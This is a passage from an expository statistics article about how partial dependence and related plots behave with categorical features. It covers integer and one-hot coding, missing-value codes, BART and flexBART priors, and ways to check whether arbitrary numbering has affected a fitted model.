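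| Source of the curves | As drawn | With multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

ALE, which is designed to cope with correlated features, had no clear advantage over partial dependence (p = 0.78 for the difference as drawn). Partial dependence was slightly ahead when the researchers scored the curves on how well they predicted actual outcomes in the classification datasets. The researchers suggest that ALE gains from avoiding extrapolation and loses about as much when features interact, but they didn't test this. SHAP's lead over partial dependence disappeared in the synthetic designs with independent features, and SHAP did slightly worse in all five of them.

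The multipliers are also an easy way to check for correlated features. In the synthetic designs with independent features, they changed the match for partial dependence by less than half a percent for every kind of model except random forests, where they made it slightly worse. They improved it by 4 to 18 percent at a correlation of 0.6, and by 4 to 59 percent at 0.85.

The improvement at 0.85 was small for the two tree ensembles and large for the other two models. As drawn, the partial dependence curves had an R² of about 0.9 for the trees, 0.62 for the support vector machine and 0.54 for the neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the smooth models' predictions are too high or too low away from the data, while leaf values limit the trees' predictions. That fits the other evidence on extrapolation, but again they did not test it. R² can also be low without any extrapolation error.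 The flat curves for x₁x₂ would have an R² of zero even if the model were exactly right at every combination. An analyst who finds a low R² should therefore look at individual curves and pairs of features before blaming extrapolation.

The averages also leave out the worst failure. The researchers removed a fourteenth real dataset because the partial dependence curves for its support vector machine matched the predictions far less well than a constant would have, and this one result dominated every average. They acknowledge that it was the clearest real example of the problem they warn about on theoretical grounds.

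## Categories coded as numbers

Data tables often store categories as numbers, a practice called integer coding. A column of districts may contain 1 for the north, 2 for the south, 3 for the east and 4 for the west, and most software will treat these numbers as quantities unless the analyst declares them to be labels. The partial dependence plot can then mislead, because its line joins codes that have no order and passes through values that do not exist, such as district 2.5. The coding can also affect the model itself. A threshold split can separate only the codes below a cut from the codes above it, so the model depends on which district happened to get which number. The analyst can remove the line by redrawing the plot, but must refit the model to remove its dependence on the numbering.

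### The same categories in two orders

Take a nominal feature with four categories, A, B, C and D, which have equal numbers of rows and mean responses of 0, 10, 0 and 10. With one row per category, no noise and no other features, the overall mean is 5 and the squared errors around it add up to 100. If the codes follow the alphabet, a tree can choose among three cuts:

| Cut | Groups | Squared error left |
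|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | A / B, C, D | 66.7 |
| Between B and C | A, B / C, D | 100 |
| Between C and D | A, B, C / D | 66.7 |

The best single split leaves two-thirds of the error, and a cut in the middle does not reduce the error. If the categories are instead numbered in the order A, C, B, D, a cut in the middle separates A and C from B and D and leaves no error.

A tree can fit the categories in alphabetical order if it is allowed enough splits. Three splits give every category its own leaf, and the tree then predicts 0, 10, 0 and 10 correctly under either numbering. The partial dependence values are also the same, because the calculation doesn't use the order, but the plots look different. A line through the codes in alphabetical order zigzags, which looks like noise or a cycle, while a line through A, C, B, D has one rising step, which looks like a threshold. Both shapes come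 from the numbering, and a plot with one bar per category avoids suggesting either.

The plotted line can also skip a category. If the grid consists of percentiles, as in Kapelner and Bleich's plots, a category with 3 percent of the rows and a code between those of two common categories may get no grid point. The plot will then show its value as somewhere between those of its neighbours.

Real ensembles have a limited number of splits, so the fault in the fit matters too. *Splitting on categorical predictors in random forests* (Wright and König, 2019) illustrates it with the task of separating odd digits from even ones in a single split. Four categories can be split into two groups in seven ways, but thresholds on the codes allow only three, none of which separates odd from even. Trying every grouping would solve this, but k categories allow 2^(k−1) − 1 groupings, or about 134 million for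 the 28 countries then in the European Union.

When the response is a number or a yes-or-no outcome, sorting the categories by their mean response and then trying only the thresholds always finds the best split. This is why the order A, C, B, D worked so well. A forest can sort the categories again at every split or just once, before it grows any trees. In all the datasets that Wright and König tried, forests that sorted once predicted at least as well as forests that tried every grouping.

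Sorting introduces bias because the order comes from the same noisy responses that the model is then fitted to. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) describes a method that sorts categories by estimated treatment effect, and warns that the bias is greater for features with many categories.

Analysts may not know which treatment their software has applied. According to *Out of (the) bag*, a comparison of random forest packages, the R package randomForest orders categories alphabetically if the column contains text. If the same column is an unordered factor, R's data type for nominal features, the package searches for good groupings. Two analysts with the same table can therefore fit different models because they read in the file differently.

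The codes can matter again when the analyst computes the curve. Suppose the rural rows in a dataset contain only categories A and B, and a tree separates these two, within its rural branch, by a cut at 1.5. To compute the partial dependence for C, the analyst relabels the rural rows as C, which has a code of 3. Because 3 is greater than 1.5, these rows go the same way as B, so an arbitrary number determines how the tree extrapolates. If the categories are sorted by mean response instead, those absent from a branch can still be sent down one side of a split, which Wright and König count as an advantage, and they at least go the same way as categories with similar responses.

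### How BART's shrinkage uses the order

Extra splits can undo a bad ordering of the categories, but BART's prior favours two-leaf trees with small leaf values, and it pulls the estimates for different categories towards one another. This pull is strongest between categories that often share a leaf. Deshpande (2024) explains in *flexBART* that, in an ensemble with very many trees, the prior correlation between the values of two categories is the probability that a random tree puts them in the same leaf.

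The probability that two categories share a leaf is easy to work out if every tree has two leaves and splits on the coded feature. With the codes in alphabetical order and three equally likely cuts, A shares a leaf with B in two trees out of three, with C in one out of three, and with D in none. Under the prior, A should therefore resemble B more than C, but the data show the opposite.

To see how much this matters, suppose the prior for each category is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the observed averages of 0, 10, 0 and 10 each have a standard error of 1.44. Combining the two gives these estimates:

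| How the trees split | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, codes in the order A, B, C, D | 2.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Thresholds, codes in the order A, C, B, D | 0.7 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| One category against the rest | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Any grouping, equally likely | 1.8 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

The observed difference between B and C is 10. The model shrinks it to 2.9 with alphabetical codes and to 5.7 with the other order, although the data and the strength of the prior are the same. The other order preserves more of the difference, but it also gives C a higher estimate than A, even though their data are identical, because C's code is next to B's. In the last two rows, every pair of categories is equally likely to share a leaf, so renumbering the categories changes nothing.

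With more data, the standard errors fall and all four rows of the table approach 0, 10, 0 and 10, so the order does most harm to rare categories. The calculation is simplified. Real BART models include larger trees and other features, but those trees also use thresholds and so favour neighbouring codes.

### Ordered categories and their spacing

The values of an ordinal feature, such as a rating of poor, fair or good, have a natural order. Threshold splits rely on such an order, so Wright and König say that random forests can treat the feature as a number. A tree's prediction for each rating is the same whether the ratings are coded 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 10.

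Changing the numeric codes of an ordinal feature can change the shape of its partial dependence plot, even when the categories stay in the same order. If the average predictions for three categories are 10, 20 and 30, the codes 1, 2, 3 give a straight line, while the codes 1, 2, 10 give a line that climbs steeply and then almost levels off. The bend comes entirely from coding the third category as 10, though an analyst might mistake it for diminishing returns. The heights of the points and the direction of the changes are safe to report for an ordinal feature, but slopes and bends are safe to report only if the codes measure a quantity.

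Changing the spacing of ordinal codes changes the plot but not the fit. Reversing the codes, so that 1 means good and 3 means poor, also leaves the fit unchanged, though it flips the curve left to right. Reordering nominal codes does change the fit. Software may code an ordinal feature in the wrong order. Alphabetical sorting, for example, orders the ratings as fair, good, poor, which puts the worst rating next to the best.

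Even when the categories are in the correct order, the response may not rise or fall steadily along it. In one simulation, Wright and König use genetic variants that a person can carry in zero, one or two copies, and only people with exactly one copy show an effect. A tree needs two splits to isolate these people because a single threshold cannot separate them from both other groups. A peak at one copy in the partial dependence plot would reflect a real effect.

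Unlike trees, models that use distances between values can fit differently when the spacing of the codes changes. If three categories have mean responses of 10, 20 and 30, a linear regression on the codes 1, 2 and 3 fits these means exactly. With the codes 1, 2 and 10 and equal numbers of rows in each category, it predicts 13.8, 15.7 and 30.5. Neural networks, support vector machines and Gaussian processes also use the size of the numbers, so their fits can change too.

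Some versions of BART also lose a little of the protection because of their prior for thresholds. Deshpande's software draws a numeric threshold uniformly from the available range. With the codes 1, 2, 10, a threshold at the top of a tree has an 8 in 9 chance of separating the last category from the other two, compared with 1 in 2 for the codes 1, 2, 3. Kapelner and Bleich's bartMachine picks thresholds from the values in the data, counting repeats, so common values are more likely to be chosen and the spacing has no effect. *Bayesian Additive Distribution Regression* (2026) converts numeric features to percentiles before drawing thresholds uniformly, which also removes the original spacing. These differences affect only the prior, and enough data will outweigh them.

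### Codes for missing values

Survey files often use a number such as 99 to mean "no answer". If the analyst leaves that code in a numeric column, the category is wrongly treated as a value on the scale.

Suppose five people give ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their responses are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A sixth person has a response of 30 but gave no rating, which is coded as 99. A linear regression of response on rating has a slope of 10 without the sixth person and 0.013 with them, because their row is so far from the rest that it nearly determines the line.

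A tree does better, but not perfectly. Any split within the real scale groups people who gave no answer with those who gave the highest rating. The best first split, between ratings 2 and 3, therefore puts the missing rating with 3, 4 and 5, and the tree predicts 37.5 for all of them. A later split can isolate the code 99, but a shallow tree may never make that split.

Coding unknown ratings as 99 also distorts the plot. An evenly spaced grid of 100 points from 1 to 99 has 94 points between 5 and 99, where there are no ratings. The real scale takes up only a small part of the plot at the left, and most of the rest is a line leading to 99. Leaving 99 off would improve the plot, but the code would still have affected the fit.

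Kapelner and Bleich avoid such codes by using separate rules for missing values. A split on a feature can send its missing values to whichever side fits the data better, or it can separate them from all the other values. When the researchers erased two known features of one car, the 95 percent interval for its predicted log price roughly doubled in width, from 0.17 to 0.36. With a code of 99, the model would have treated the car as having an extreme value, rather than as a car about which less was known.

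A partial dependence plot can show "missing" as a separate point beside the curve. Some models also use a yes-or-no column that records whether a value is missing. An analyst who sets everyone's age to 40 must also set this column to "no", or some rows will have an age of 40 but still be marked as missing an age.

### One column per category

The usual alternative to integer coding is one-hot coding, which replaces a categorical feature with one column per category. A row in category B has a 1 in column B and a 0 in the others. This removes the false order but introduces another way to compute the plot incorrectly.

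Partial dependence software that treats each category's column as a separate feature sets column B to 1 in every row and leaves the other columns alone. Rows from category A are then marked as both A and B. When the software sets column B to 0, rows from category B are marked as having no category.

The results can be badly wrong even for a perfect model. Here are two models for the four-category example, with each letter standing for its column:

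f = 10·B + 10·D

f = 10 − 10·A − 10·C

Both models predict 0, 10, 0 and 10 for the four real categories, so no test on real data could distinguish them. Changing column B alone gives them different plots. For the model that uses B and D, the average prediction rises from 2.5 to 12.5, higher than the prediction for any category. For the model that uses A and C, it stays at 5, as if being in category B made no difference.

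The remedy is to set the whole group of columns together. To compute the value for B, the analyst puts 1 in column B and 0 in A, C and D for every row. With this method, both models give 0, 10, 0 and 10 for A, B, C and D. The easiest way to ensure that the columns change together is to overwrite the original categorical column before the software creates the one-hot columns. Kapelner and Bleich follow the same principle when they test whether body style affects car prices. They shuffle the body styles before creating the columns, so every car still has exactly one style.

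Other explanation methods have the same problem. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) give the example of a medical prediction that depends on whether a patient smokes. If smokers and non-smokers have separate columns, an explanation can credit a patient's low risk both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker. The researchers add up the SHAP values of all the columns to get the feature's total. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) points out that splitting one feature into several columns changes how many features share the credit, which affects the values for every feature in the model.

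One-hot columns can also distort the fit. BART picks a feature at random for a split, so a feature with 22 categories gets 22 chances to be picked. When users weight the features in Kapelner and Bleich's software, it reduces the weight of these columns by default so that together they count as one numeric feature.

### Splits that can group categories

A split on a one-hot column separates one category from all the rest, so a tree that repeats such splits can only remove categories one at a time. Deshpande counted the ways such a tree can divide the categories among its leaves. With five categories, it can produce 27 of the 52 possible divisions, and with ten, 1,014 of 115,975, or less than 1 percent.

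For four categories, the count is 12 of the 15 possible divisions, and the missing three are the divisions into two pairs. The example needs one of these, A and C against B and D. Integer codes allow even fewer divisions, 8 of the 15 for four categories and only 512 for ten. An ensemble is less limited than a single tree because it can add up the effects of several trees, but the prior still determines which categories the model treats as similar.

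Deshpande wrote flexBART, a version of BART whose splits can send any group of categories to either side. When the sampler proposes a split on a categorical feature, it assigns each available category to either side with equal probability.

In simulations, Deshpande compared flexBART with BART using one-hot columns. The data had ten numeric features and one nominal feature with ten categories, and the response depended on the numeric features in different ways for different categories. These are the results for 5,000 training rows, averaged over 50 datasets:

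| How the categories differ | flexBART's mean squared error, compared with one-hot BART |
|---|---|
| Four categories follow one formula and six follow another | 18% lower |
| Categories share some parts of their formulas | 13% lower |
| The formula changes gradually from the first category to the last | 20% lower |
| One category differs from the other nine | Somewhat higher |

This exception is expected because flexBART assigns categories to sides at random, which tends to produce groups of similar size, so it has difficulty isolating a single unusual category. One-hot splits separate one category from all the others. Neither prior is neutral, and the better choice depends on whether the analyst expects several groups of similar categories or one outlier.

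Deshpande also tested target encoding, which replaces each category with its average response. It often did worse than one-hot coding when the categories followed two different formulas. Sorting by average response is ideal for a single split on the category alone, but two categories can have similar averages even when the other features affect the response very differently in each. Deshpande did not test arbitrary integer codes, which might have done well when the formula changed gradually, because the categories then happened to be numbered in a real order.

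flexBART had a lower average error than one-hot BART on 12 of 16 real datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on 10. Some of the gains were tiny, but on one insurance dataset, the share of variation left unexplained fell from about 30 percent to 2 percent.

The difference was also large in a model of baseball umpires' decisions, where each season involves about 100 umpires, 100 catchers, 700 pitchers and 1,000 batters. One-hot BART misclassified 18.4 percent of pitches in the test data, flexBART 8.6 percent and target encoding 8.8 percent. The prior helps explain one-hot BART's higher error. Among two-leaf trees that split on the umpire, one-hot coding puts any given pair of 100 umpires in the same leaf 98 percent of the time, while flexBART does so just under half the time. One-hot BART's prior therefore treats umpires as nearly all alike.

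These tests measured predictions, not partial dependence, but if a model shrinks real differences between categories, the bars in its partial dependence plot will also be too similar in height.

### A survey, some cars and five states

Friedman handles mixed data sensibly in his analysis of the shopper survey. He treats occupation, which has nine values, as categorical and education, which has six, as numeric. The plots use bars for categorical features and lines for numeric ones. Treating education as a number is safe for the fit because its levels are ordered and the model consists of trees.

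The shape of the line for education is less reliable. Friedman describes the codes for age and education as consecutive equal intervals. Code 5 for age stands for 45 to 54, so if every interval covered ten years, code 1 would stand for ages 5 to 14. Few children that young fill in questionnaires about their income, so the intervals for young people are probably narrower. Changing the spacing would alter how steeply the line rises before its peak, but the peak would stay at 45 to 54.

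Income, the response, also has only nine values in this survey. The spacing of feature codes doesn't affect trees, but the spacing of response codes does, because trees average the responses. If the nine values are codes for income brackets, a rise of one unit means one bracket, which could be a few thousand dollars at the bottom of the scale and much more near the top.

The What-If Tool, an application for examining fitted models, also uses lines for numeric features and columns for categorical ones. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, demonstrate it on US census data, with education level drawn as columns. The columns avoid suggesting that the steps between levels are equal. The tool shows only the most common categories, so a rare one may be missing. For an ordinal feature, the model can use the order of the levels, and the plot can then show one column per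 level in that order.

A nominal feature can also share a plot with a numeric one. In *Nonparametric Machine Learning and Efficient Computation with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, Sparapani, Spanbauer and McCulloch (2021) plot the probability of chronic pain against body mass index, with separate curves for men and women. Gender has no axis, so readers can't read off a value halfway between the two.

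Kapelner and Bleich took a greater risk with the car-price model whose curves for horsepower and stroke appeared earlier. They converted two nominal features to numbers but did not say which. One was probably the number of cylinders, which appears in their results as a single column, while body style and type of drive appear as one-hot columns. If so, that conversion did no harm, because six cylinders are more than four. Converting the type of fuel system could have done harm, because the types have no natural order.

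They also dropped the name of the manufacturer because it had 22 categories. With 160 cars, that is about seven per manufacturer, so any estimate of its effect would have been rough. But without the name, the curve for horsepower will include part of the name's value if some manufacturers charge more for their name and also build more powerful cars. A model that can group manufacturers, such as flexBART, would be worth trying.

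Integer coding does not always damage the result. In *Technical Report*, a paper on their model-free stratification method, Parr and Wilson (2020) simulated temperatures in five US states. The base temperatures were 90 for Arizona, 70 for California, 40 for Colorado, 80 for Nevada and 60 for Washington, with a seasonal cycle and noise added. Partial dependence, ALE and their own method all recovered the differences between states correctly.

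Alphabetical codes are a small handicap even here. On the base temperatures alone, the best single threshold leaves 59 percent of the squared error, compared with 27 percent when the codes are ordered by temperature. A model with enough data and splits can make up the difference. The states were also independent of the other features, so relabelling an Arizona row as Colorado did not create an unusual combination. A line through the five values would still have been misleading. It would have shown a deep valley at Colorado only because Colorado comes between California and Nevada in the alphabet.

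ALE needs an order even for nominal features, because it adds up differences between neighbours. It places categories next to each other if their rows have similar values of the other features. Parr and Wilson warn that neighbouring categories can still be very different in meaning, so moving a row from one to the next remains risky. Their own method compares categories without ordering them, but when it groups rows with similar values of the other features, it treats any categorical ones among them as integer codes.

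### Checking the codes

Some software makes the analyst decide how to treat categories. In *StochTree*, a paper on a newer BART package, Herren, Hahn and colleagues (2025) instruct users to mark each categorical column as ordered or unordered before fitting. They also list bartz, a BART package for graphics processors that accepts only continuous features, so its users must code categories as numbers themselves.

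If a fitted model may contain arbitrary codes, the analyst can change them and see what happens:

1. Give the categories new codes in a random order, refit the model with the same settings, and compute the partial dependence for each category.
2. Repeat this for several orders, and match the results by the names of the categories.
3. Refit the model several times with the original codes, changing only the random seed.

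If the values for a category vary much more between orders than between seeds, the numbering is affecting the fit. In the BART example, the difference between B and C would rise from 2.9 to 5.7 when the order changed from A, B, C, D to A, C, B, D. Four categories have 24 possible orders, but reversing an order allows the same splits, so only 12 are distinct.

Another useful check is to fit a model that treats the feature as unordered and compare its plot and error on held-out rows with those of the original model. If the plots agree, the analyst can keep the original model and replace the line in its plot with bars. In scikit-learn 1.9.0, this comparison requires the direct method.

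This check tests only the coding. A feature that passes can still have misleading bars because of extrapolation, which may affect every version of the model in the same way.

### Why smoothing makes it worse

Smoothing a zigzag can reverse the results for nominal categories, though an analyst may want to do it because jagged curves often come from noise. Replacing each value in the sequence 0, 10, 0, 10 with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours gives 5, 3.3, 6.7 and 5. Category B's mean is 10 points above C's, but the smoothed curve puts it 3.3 points below.

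A monotonicity constraint also fails, because the closest sequence that never falls is 0, 5, 5, 10, which hides the difference between B and C. Soft trees, which blend the predictions on either side of a threshold, would mix B with C to some extent just because their codes are adjacent.

Smoothing assumes that neighbours are alike. *A Bayesian Magnitude-Composition Model for Tree-Size Distributions and Stand-Tables* (2026), a paper about counting trees in forests, treats smoothing across size classes as reasonable because adjacent classes contain trees of similar size. It does not smooth across species or ownership types, because these have no natural neighbours.

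Differences between nominal categories can still be partly noise, especially for categories with few observations. The appropriate correction pulls every category towards the overall average, and pulls rare categories more strongly, regardless of their codes. The bottom two rows of the BART table show this correction, which moves each category by the same amount because all four have the same number of observations.

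Some categories have neighbours but no order. Deshpande modelled crime in Philadelphia's census tracts, where adjacent tracts are often alike but no numbering could put every tract next to all its neighbours. flexBART can use a map of which tracts adjoin, so that each split divides a connected area into two connected parts. In a simulation on the same map, where the response jumped between areas, the typical error for tracts left out of the training was 39.0 with one-hot coding, 29.8 with random groupings, and between 3.7 and 7.0 with the four ways of splitting that used the map.
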